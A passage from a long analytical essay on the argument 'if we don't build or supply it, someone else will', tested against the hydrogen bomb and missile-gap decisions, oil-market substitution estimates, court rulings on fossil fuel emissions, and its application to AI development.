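The American project contradicted R4, the premise that our building a technology does not make others build it sooner. It showed Stalin that the bomb worked and that a power he distrusted had one, and Fuchs gave him a blueprint from it. It is much less clear that a demonstration on an island would have calmed him. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the weapon against Russia and would do anything to have his own. They also think that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would be political suicide, especially once the public heard about Soviet atomic spies. An island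 test would have revealed the same power that Hiroshima did. Franck's committee was right that a race was coming, but not bombing Japan might not have been enough to prevent it.

### The hydrogen bomb: a claim about a rival that was true

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Roosevelt had made a lonely decision to pursue the atomic bomb out of "false fear" of what Hitler was doing. The hydrogen bomb, by contrast, he attributed to two national decisions, one in Washington and one in Moscow.

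After the Soviet test of 1949, a few American officials and scientists began arguing in secret about the "Super", a bomb in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane or ship could carry. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for making American nuclear weapons, proposed an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. At his request, the commission put the question to its scientific advisers.

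The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Robert Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October. Its members gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight who were present opposed a crash programme. They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the weapon. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Their case did not depend entirely on what Stalin would do, because they thought that if the Soviet Union did use a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

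In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States and other nations to renounce it in a joint pledge. They argued that even without inspectors, a rival who cheated would eventually have to test the weapon, and the United States could probably detect the test.

Lilienthal's memorandum to Truman (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, lists the technical points on which all five commissioners agreed, including that the Russians knew the ideas and could probably build a Super about as fast as the Americans, and that American instruments would detect the first Soviet test. The commissioners also accepted that two programmes would intensify the arms race. But David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two colleagues advised against development "at this time", while Strauss and Gordon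 Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls first, and to build the weapon if that failed.

Strauss (1949) set out his own case in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* on 25 November. He no longer proposed the approach to Moscow and instead asked for development at the highest priority. He argued that the weapon was probably feasible and within Soviet competence, that a government of atheists would not give it up on moral grounds, and that a Soviet project "started some years ago" might be nearly finished. He offered no evidence that such a project existed.

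Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a still more urgent letter. He warned that Stalin might have the Super within "three years, two years, or even less". His evidence was circumstantial too. German scientists in the Soviet Union had studied suitable reactors, Stalin needed a success to restore communist prestige, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on the low temperatures that liquid deuterium required. But Kapitza had quarrelled with Beria, and Stalin had dismissed him from his own institute in 1946.

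McMahon's arguments were stronger when he attacked his opponents' reasoning. Western intelligence had recently misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years, so its lack of reports about a Soviet Super proved little. He also thought the case against the weapon was inconsistent. If it added nothing to the bombs America already had, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was as terrible as its critics thought, it could decide a war. By his figures, destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or about 143 ordinary atomic bombs.

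The physicist Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, had made the plainest claim of inevitability in October 1945. He told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. He thought any international control would be more stable once people understood the full extent of the problem. Teller treated a few years' delay as hardly worth having, but a ban on testing could work only during that delay, before anyone had tested.

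Truman decided to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him. In a paper that Bundy quotes, they wrote that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing the weapon. An assistant to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, probably relying on Acheson's account, reported that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman replied that in that case "we have no choice".

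Truman had asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but his conclusion depended on whether they would. Archives have since shown that they were already working on one. A Soviet group began theoretical work on thermonuclear weapons in 1946, and in 1948 the government set up another, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. By the end of that year Sakharov had a design, the "layer cake", which placed thermonuclear fuel between shells of uranium. Truman's decision came more than a year later, so it cannot have started the Soviet programme. It may have sped up the work, since on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after his announcement, the Soviet government ordered work on a bomb.

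In his memoirs Sakharov wrote that the Soviet leaders understood the weapon's potential and "nothing could have dissuaded them from going forward with its development". He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1949 and took no part in such decisions, so he is an informed but indirect witness to Stalin's intentions. Holloway's research in the records supports Sakharov's view. Nobody has found evidence that Moscow hesitated, and the majority of Oppenheimer's committee had little basis for hoping that an American example would impress Stalin. Bundy, a friend of Oppenheimer, concedes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for that hope.

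### Whether Truman missed a chance

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to think the committee's advice was basically correct. He made the case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York 1975), written after the United States had declassified the committee's report. His argument does not assume that Stalin would have held back. The United States tested its first full thermonuclear device in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The Soviet test of August 1953 used Sakharov's "layer cake" design and yielded about 0.4 megatons. The Soviets did not test a bomb on the more powerful two-stage principle until November 1955. After comparing the tests in detail, York concluded that if the Americans had done nothing until August 1953, they would still have had time to match the Soviet programme, and their far larger stock of atomic bombs would have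 protected them in the meantime. Bundy calls Strauss's claim that Truman acted "in the very nick of time" almost certainly nonsense.

York argued against the urgency that people drew from R2, not against R2 itself. If a country can catch up after its rival has revealed what it is doing, it can safely wait. Bundy accepted this as a technical argument but not as a political one, because a president who had held back and then seen the Soviets succeed would have suffered terrible political damage. Bundy thought that Truman, who faced a choice between building the weapon and renouncing it alone, was right to build it.

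In Bundy's view, the missed chance was a third option, a ban on thermonuclear tests. No country could be sure that a thermonuclear bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from outside its borders. A ban would therefore not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, the issue on which earlier proposals for controlling atomic energy had failed. Laboratories could have continued theoretical work. If the Soviet Union had tested anyway, the United States would have known and, by York's estimate, had time to respond. McMahon disputed the claim that tests could be detected. He had heard that distant instruments would not pick up the traces of tritium and deuterium, though he granted that the blast of a full-sized Super could hardly go unnoticed.

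Lilienthal told Truman in one sentence of his memorandum that two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, would renounce the weapon only if the Soviet Union did the same. He also recorded that Strauss and Dean wanted to talk to Moscow first. Bundy therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote that no one presented such a choice to Truman. But nobody developed either idea into a proposal or asked Fermi or Rabi to explain theirs. The scientist Vannevar Bush tried to revive the idea in 1952, before the first American test, but it reached no higher than Acheson.

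It is unclear whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban. Sakharov's evidence concerns the United States stopping alone, not a ban that would have exposed cheating. McMahon had noticed a reason for Stalin to refuse. If the Kremlin could not match America's output of atomic bombs, its logical strategy was to excel at hydrogen bombs, and a ban would have kept it behind. Bundy himself did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. At most, the evidence suggests that proposing a ban would have done the United States little military harm, and that Americans' certainty about Soviet development discouraged them from proposing one.

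Oppenheimer eventually dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his coming to believe that a Soviet bomb was inevitable. But he changed his mind after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and at his 1954 security hearing he said the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue about it. The design may have mattered more to him than the claim that a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

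### The missile gap

The third claim was about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have, since both countries were already developing them. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles within a year or two and 500 by about 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961 against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Senate and campaigned on it in 1960.

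The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears of a missile gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to gain from a strength he did not have. His first missile was enormous and slow to fuel, and he deployed very few while his engineers worked on better ones. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found no large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. He enlarged the American missile programme anyway, under pressure from Congress and the armed forces.

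In June 1961 the official American estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, though the Air Force argued for more and the Army and Navy for only a few. Satellite photographs of most of the likely sites settled the dispute, and by September the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers. The missile gap favoured the United States, which had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines.

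Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The programme kept growing after September, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles at sea. McNamara had resisted Air Force requests for several times as many Minutemen, while some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. He settled on 1,000 partly because of what Congress and the Air Force would accept. Correcting the belief in a gap may have prevented an even larger force, but it did not reduce the programme to the size it would have been without the scare.

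Khrushchev responded in 1962 by sending medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. This brought on the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. After he had to withdraw the missiles, his government and its successor expanded the Soviet intercontinental force from a few dozen missiles in 1962 to about 1,500 in the early 1970s, well above the American number. The force reached the thousand missiles Alsop had predicted, but most of a decade later than he expected.

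McNamara gave the best-known account of this sequence in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few missiles but could have built many, and that American planners had no evidence it meant to but prepared for the worst plausible case. With better information, he admitted, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He believed the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and described a general "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's preparations, offensive or defensive, set off preparations by the other.

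The theory suited McNamara, who was trying to head off a large missile defence system, although he announced a small one, meant to defend against China, in the same speech. It also fits the rest of the 1960s poorly. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from that decade with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and reported in 1974 that the forecasts had usually been too low. The Soviet build-up continued after the American total had levelled off, which is not what a theory of simple reaction predicts. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting parity with the United States, as did Soviet missile designers and generals for wanting orders. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one faster and larger, but a smaller American force might not have kept Soviet numbers low.

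### Three verdicts, and why the weapons stayed

| Decision | Claim about the rival | What the rival was doing | Did the claim change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Germany might build it first | Small-scale research, with no industrial bomb effort after 1942 | Yes at the start: it probably brought the bomb forward by years. No by 1945, when work went on without it. |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | The Soviet Union could build it and would | Working on designs since the late 1940s | Probably not whether someone built it. It may have sped up both sides and left a test ban untried. |
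| Missile build-up, 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles | About four operational launchers in 1961 | Yes, in speed and numbers. It probably contributed to the later Soviet build-up. |

Both countries kept their weapons for decades after everyone understood the danger, and none of these verdicts explains why. The political scientist Matthew Rendall offers an explanation in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which he summarised for an online forum in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people that something threatens all humanity and calls for extraordinary measures. Rendall argues that this failed in the 1940s because people disagreed about whether the bomb was such a threat. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government,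 but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had organised their defence around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects.

Rendall's other explanation is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. If deterrence had, as an illustration, a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of failure would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and about 63% over a century. Each government can reasonably expect no disaster during its own term, while later generations bear most of the risk. Rendall does not think voters calculate this coldly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians saw a sizeable chance that nuclear war would kill them but did not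 name it among their country's main problems, apparently because it seemed distant and beyond their control. Leaders may err in the opposite direction. In *A Towering Achievement of a Narrow Type*, a review of Holloway's latest book, Shaw (2026) says that the heads of nuclear states wildly overestimate their control over whether a nuclear war happens.

Rendall concludes that deterrence is bound to fail if states rely on it forever. This follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. But if the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never reach 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether governments can keep making the weapons safer, and Rendall sees little sign that they are trying hard enough.

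Lock-in also changes how well the replaceability argument works. A president in the 1970s who said that the Soviet Union would keep its missiles whatever America did would very probably have been right, partly because of what both governments had built since 1945. The same claim about Germany in 1942 would have been wrong.

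## "If we do not supply it, someone else will": the test from fossil fuels

The archives show what Germany and the Soviet Union were doing while the United States built its bombs, but not what they would have done if it had not built them. Economists can estimate the equivalent response for oil, because producers and consumers react to price changes and leave records of what they bought and sold. Governments and companies have long defended new mines and oil fields by arguing that someone else would supply the fuel anyway, and judges in several countries have had to decide whether to accept that argument.

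The most extreme version of this argument holds that other producers replace every barrel one producer withholds, a replacement rate of 100%. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, call this "perfect substitution" and note that people have used it to argue for more drilling in the United States.

### How to work out the replacement rate

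Suppose a country closes a profitable oil field. The world market now has less oil, so the price rises. The higher price leads other producers to pump more and consumers to use less. The price stops rising once the extra production and the reduced consumption together equal the lost output.

Economists measure such responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price goes up by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for the same rise. It is negative, since people buy less when oil costs more, so d here stands for its size without the minus sign. If the country withdraws a small share of world supply, w%, and the price rises by x%, then:

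- Extra output from other producers = s × x
- Fall in consumption = d × x
- Together they close the gap, so w = (s + d) × x
- Replacement rate = (s × x) / w = s/(s + d)

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.4, withdrawing 1% of the world's oil raises the price by 1%. Other producers then supply 0.6% more, which replaces 60% of the withdrawn oil, and consumers use 0.4% less, which accounts for the other 40%.

The replacement rate would reach 100% only if consumers bought the same amount at any price (d = 0) or other producers offered unlimited extra oil at the existing price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible. Drivers can travel less or buy electric cars, and most producers need a higher price before they will drill costlier wells. A cartel such as OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, might replace all the withheld oil for a while if it wanted to hold the price steady and had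 idle wells. Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities because drivers and producers can't change much within a few months.

An exception is the model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931, in which the owners of a fixed stock of oil choose only when to extract it and eventually extract it all. A higher price may lead them to extract some oil sooner, but it doesn't increase the total, so if one country leaves its oil in the ground for good, nobody ever replaces it. The claim that all other producers will extract everything they own, whatever happens, is therefore a reason for a country to leave its own oil in the ground. Prest and colleagues reject the model because the evidence for it is weak and cheap alternatives will probably leave some oil unsold.

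Consumers who cut back face a similar problem, since their restraint lowers the price and encourages other people to burn more. With the same elasticities, cutting demand by a barrel reduces world consumption by only 0.6 barrels. But if one group of countries cuts production by a barrel and another cuts demand by a barrel, the price does not change and consumption falls by the full barrel. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) recommends pursuing both kinds of policy together for this reason.

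### What the estimates show

The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day, mostly from the Canadian oil sands. President Obama said in 2013 that he would approve it only if it did not significantly worsen carbon pollution. The State Department calculated that it might add up to 27 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, mainly because producing oil from the sands takes more energy than producing ordinary crude. This estimate did not include any increase in global oil consumption.

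*Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) included that effect using a simple model of supply and demand. In the model, each extra barrel from the oil sands raised world consumption by about 0.6 barrels and so displaced only 0.4 barrels from other producers. The pipeline could therefore add as much as 110 million tonnes a year to emissions, four times the State Department's highest figure (Climate Home News, *Keystone climate impact ‘four times’ greater than US govt estimate*).

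The bottom of their range was zero, which assumes that companies would have extracted the same oil anyway and sent it by rail. That is a replaceability argument about transport, and a model of the oil market cannot settle it. Lazarus and Erickson (2014), replying to the energy analyst Michael Levi, acknowledged "deep uncertainties" and said their main point was that far too few assessments considered market effects at all. President Biden cancelled the pipeline's permit in 2021, and Canadian production has kept growing without it. This suggests that 110 million tonnes was too high, although production might have grown faster with the pipeline.

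Norway wants to cut emissions but also exports a great deal of oil. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2017) compares the cost of reducing world emissions by burning less fuel in Norway with the cost of doing so by extracting less Norwegian oil. It estimates how much of each reduction other countries would undo, and it measures the cost of extracting less by the profits Norway would lose on its least profitable oil. In the cheapest mix, about two thirds of the reduction came from extracting less, even though other producers would replace part of the oil.

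By contrast, the consultancy Rystad Energy concluded in a 2023 study for the Norwegian energy ministry that more Norwegian production would lower world emissions. The disagreement is partly about gas, which can displace coal, and partly about how dirty the competing supplies are. Because Norway sells both oil and gas, an estimate for oil alone can't settle the matter.

Prest and colleagues tried to allow for differences between sources of oil. Their formula is:

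Fall in emissions = emissions from the withheld barrel − (replacement rate × emissions from a replacement barrel)

A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions, from extraction to burning. If other oil-sands producers supply the replacement, withholding the barrel cuts emissions by about 280 kilograms, which implies that they replace about 57% of the barrel. If the replacement comes from a typical mix of the world's fields, the cut is about 350 kilograms, because most oil is cleaner to produce.

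They ran 1.53 million simulations using data on 586 oil and gas fields, varying the elasticities and emissions within ranges from other research. Withholding oil reduced emissions in nearly 99% of the simulations, usually by 40–50% of what the withheld oil would have caused. The exceptions mostly involved unlikely swaps, such as oil sands replacing light crude. The 99% shows that the result holds across the values they tried, not how likely their model of the oil market is to be right. Still, the replaceability argument could hold completely only if the model were wrong about something basic, such as whether people buy less oil when it costs more.

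On these estimates, someone else will indeed supply it, but only about half of it.

### How courts have treated the argument

An American appeals court rejected the assumption of perfect substitution in *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017). The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, had approved four leases in Wyoming that held about two billion tons of coal. The bureau claimed that refusing them would not change the country's emissions because power stations would buy just as much coal elsewhere. The judges called this irrational. Removing so much cheap coal from the market should raise the price, and some power companies would then switch to other fuels.

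In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), another appeals court threw out the approval of an oil project off northern Alaska. Officials had calculated that emissions would be higher without the project, since the replacement oil would come from countries with weaker environmental rules. But they had left out the increase in foreign consumption that would follow when more oil from Alaska lowered the world price. The judges told the government to estimate this effect or explain properly why it could not.

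Neither ruling required officials to refuse a project. Officials could have accepted that other producers would replace only 60% of the fuel, published that figure and approved the project anyway. The US Supreme Court has since given officials more freedom, holding in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that regulators who approved a railway to carry oil out of Utah did not have to assess emissions from the drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

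European judges have recently asked for more. In the British case of *Finch* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that Surrey's county council had acted unlawfully in approving oil wells without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The majority treated those emissions as an effect of the wells because somebody would inevitably burn the oil once it left the ground. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, also cited a United Nations report estimating that for each barrel left undeveloped in one region, the world consumes 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels in the long run.

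In November 2025, Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal ruled on how officials should account for replacement supply when assessing a field's emissions. According to *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment*, a summary by the law firm Schjødt, officials must start from gross emissions, which are all the emissions from burning the field's oil and gas. Net emissions, which subtract the emissions from oil and gas that other producers would have supplied instead, can only be supplementary information. Officials may consider them when deciding whether to approve a field despite the harm, but can't use them to avoid assessing the harm.

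The case then went to the Supreme Court, which on 13 November 2026 invalidated the approvals for the Breidablikk and Tyrving fields and the Yggdrasil area in the North Sea. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026) records that all eleven judges wanted officials to assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas. By six to five, the court also required officials to consider these emissions together with those from every existing and approved project on the Norwegian shelf. The ministry must reconsider, but the ruling does not automatically end the licences. *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences*, by Little, Pedersen and colleagues, reported that the energy minister told AFP production did not have to stop.

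An Australian judge, Brian Preston, went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) and rejected the replaceability argument partly on principle. A company that wanted to open a coking coal mine argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy their coal from other mines. Preston was not convinced, because other governments might refuse new mines too. He also held that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because some other, hypothetical project might cause it. The mine's effects on the nearby town and landscape also counted heavily against it, so the climate reasoning did not decide the case alone.

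Other courts have accepted the argument. In Queensland, the Land Court found that power stations would burn about as much coal whether or not the proposed Alpha mine opened, and the state's Court of Appeal upheld its approach in 2016.

The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell over its emissions. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered the company to cut them by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030, including those from customers burning its products. Shell had argued that competitors would take its place. The judges doubted this, and held that it would not release Shell from its own responsibility even if it were true. The Court of Appeal overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit emissions but found too little scientific basis for a fixed percentage. As Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026) explains,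 the court also accepted a version of Shell's argument, that lower sales by Shell might not lower world emissions if other suppliers met the demand.

The appeal judges were concerned that Shell, which sells much more fuel than it produces, could have met the target by reselling less of other companies' fuel. Another trader would then have sold the same fuel to the same customers. The replacement rate for a middleman is close to 100%, because no oil stays in the ground when one stops trading. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, made the broader claim that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for fuels such as petrol and diesel (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). That is reasonable if only the seller changes, but if less oil reached the market, the price would rise and customers would buy less.

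Milieudefensie sued again in April 2026, this time to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields. According to Manifest, Shell argues that other producers would develop the same resources. Shell could be right even if the replacement rate for oil is only about half. The formula applies only to oil that stays in the ground, and if a competitor takes over a field that Shell gives up, the competitor extracts that oil instead. A government can prevent this by refusing to license the field to anyone, but a company usually can't.

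In the older case, which the Dutch Supreme Court heard in May 2026, Milieudefensie accuses Shell of contradicting itself. According to the group's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*, Shell warns that cutting its emissions would endanger energy supplies, but also says that other companies would sell the oil and gas instead. Both claims can be partly true, since the market still loses some oil at a replacement rate of 60%, but they cannot both be fully true. Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

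A French court has ruled against a similar defence. On 25 June 2026 it held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie says the company had argued that such a duty would have no effect, and that the judges rejected this.

### When replaceability is an excuse

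If others would replace half the oil a producer withholds, withholding it still prevents half the harm, so the producer has at most half an excuse. Philosophers have been more interested in cases where one person's refusal would make no noticeable difference.

Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes just one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager can notice the effect of any single bandit's theft, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover thought we should divide the harm among the acts that produce it, instead of counting each act as harmless because its effect is too small to notice.

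That principle covers tiny contributions to a large harm, but not cases where one person could do the whole harm alone and someone else would do it if they refused. For these cases Glover considered a rule he drew from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in evil even if it will happen anyway. He was wary of the rule because it can put a person's own moral purity above what happens to the victims.

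Derek Parfit took up the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but both obviously did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

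Oil producers fit this description well. With the elasticities from the earlier example, if one of a hundred equal-sized producers closes, world consumption falls by 0.4%. The hundred separate effects add up to only 40% of the oil people burn, so the other 60% is attributed to no producer. But if all hundred closed, nobody would be left to replace them and there would be no oil to burn. The majority on Norway's Supreme Court guarded against a related mistake when it told officials to consider a field's emissions alongside those of the whole shelf.

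Parfit's principle is harder to apply when the replacement has not yet acted. Both gunmen in his example fired, but if Shell drills a field that another company would otherwise have drilled, only Shell has done anything, and it seems strange to say that the two companies harmed anyone together.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that an act is sometimes excusable because someone else would have done it anyway. The best-known example comes from one of their critics, Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described an unemployed chemist called George. An older colleague offers to find George work at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns the job down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A consequentialist would probably tell George to take it, because his family needs the money and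 the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this answer ignored the fact that George would be spending his life on work he believes is wrong. In a 2014 paper on career choice, William MacAskill defended the consequentialist side, arguing that someone who takes a morally controversial but well-paid job to give the money away may do little extra harm, since another person would otherwise have done the job.

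If someone more dangerous is certain to take the job George refuses, the consequentialists have a good case. His refusal would help nobody and would be hard to defend to the people the weapons might kill. But this is seldom certain, and consequentialists have to count small probabilities too. If there is a 5% chance that the laboratory finds nobody else, his refusal prevents, in expectation, 5% of the harm that an empty post would prevent. And if many chemists refuse to work on weapons, laboratories must pay more to fill their posts and will probably hire fewer people.

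People who rely on the excuse can also make it truer. If Norway approves a field because other countries will keep drilling, and those countries approve theirs because Norway will, each government helps create the replacement supply that the others cite to justify their approvals.

### From barrels to weapons and AI systems

AI companies have also used the replaceability argument, but the replacement rate for oil does not carry over directly to an AI system or a weapon. The damage from oil depends on how much people burn, so if other producers replace 60% of a withheld barrel, 40% of the benefit of withholding it remains. With a weapon, or an AI system that could escape human control, a single builder may be enough to cause a disaster. The benefit of refraining then depends on the chance, r, that somebody else builds it anyway.

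It also matters who that somebody is. The emissions formula of Prest and colleagues already allows for cleaner and dirtier replacements, and a version of it works for other dangers. Refraining lowers the risk if:

Danger if we build it > r × danger if they build it

Suppose our system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 20% chance. Refraining lowers the risk only if r, the chance of replacement, is below 50%. If the rival is just as careful as we are, refraining lowers the risk whenever r is below 100%. Premise R3, that the result will be at least as bad in their hands, therefore affects the answer as much as r does. Analysts can measure the emissions of an oil field, but builders have to judge their own carefulness, and they may overrate it. If two rivals each believe that the other is twice as dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, and both may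 build because of that belief.

Delay also matters more for weapons and AI than for fossil fuels. A barrel of oil burned in 2040 instead of 2030 does nearly as much damage in the long run. But a weapon that arrives ten years later may come too late to be used in a war, and a later AI system may arrive after researchers have learned to control it. If two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, refraining from building the system would have some value even if a rival were certain to build it two years later. The benefits argument would still apply to those two years, because people would also wait longer for any good the system could do.

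The largest difference between oil and weapons is how rivals react. A producer who sells more oil lowers the price, which discourages other producers, whereas a country that builds a new weapon tends to frighten its rivals into building one. If a country holds back in an assurance game, its rival may hold back too, so the replacement rate could be negative. That is impossible in the oil formula as long as a higher price makes other producers pump more.

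AI development partly resembles the oil market and partly an arms race. If an AI company closed, its competitors could take on its engineers, computer chips and customers, and would probably expand, as oil producers do when a rival cuts output. But a company that releases an impressive system also shows its competitors what is possible and helps them raise money to match it. Economists can estimate elasticities for oil from decades of prices and sales, but there is no such record for a first-of-its-kind AI system, so the claim that a competitor would have built it just as soon is a guess.

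## Promised benefits and the money they attract

Officials, companies and investors have used the benefits argument to promote nuclear power, fossil fuels and AI, with or without a rival to point to. The argument can help fulfil itself, because large promises attract money, and the people who spend it then need the promises to come true.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency. Scientists would use it in farming and medicine, and to bring electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries.

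Some people in Washington hoped the promise would also help the weapons programme. Stefan Possony, a strategist who advised the government on psychological warfare, argued that people would accept the atomic bomb much more readily if atomic energy was also doing something constructive. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000. Possony's remark is evidence of a motive, but rivalry with the Soviet Union was a stronger cause of the build-up, which might have gone just as far without Atoms for Peace.

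Lewis Strauss, who had pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, made the most famous promise in September 1954 as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He told science writers that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter" and would know of great famines only from history. Historians disagree about whether he meant nuclear fission or the secret research on fusion. Most engineers at the time hoped only that nuclear power would one day compete with coal.

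The federal government paid for much of the early research on nuclear reactors, and in 1957 Congress limited what the industry would owe after an accident. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but utilities took the low prices as evidence that nuclear power had become cheap and ordered dozens more. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had about 100, which produced a fifth of its electricity, and utilities had cancelled more than 100 others.

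Strauss's promise was partly true. Nuclear power came to supply a fifth of American electricity, which is a large benefit, but customers still paid for the amount they used. The programme also did harm that he hadn't mentioned. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

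### Fossil fuels as necessary and unavoidable

Oil companies could point to benefits that people already had. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) examined how ExxonMobil did so, both before and after Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. They collected 180 company documents about climate change: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 76 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. The advertorials all appeared in The New York Times between 1972 and 2009.

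Supran and Oreskes first used software to find words that the company used much more in public than in private. For example, "demand" occurs 40 times in the advertorials and 21 times in the internal papers. The advertorials are about half as long in total, so the rates are about 1.2 and 0.3 per thousand words. Dividing the first rate by the sum of both gives what they call a frequency score, which is 0.8 for "demand". Scores range from 0 for words that occur only in the internal papers to 1 for words that occur only in the advertorials. "Fossil fuel" scores 0.11 because the phrase is about eight times as frequent in the internal papers as in the advertorials.

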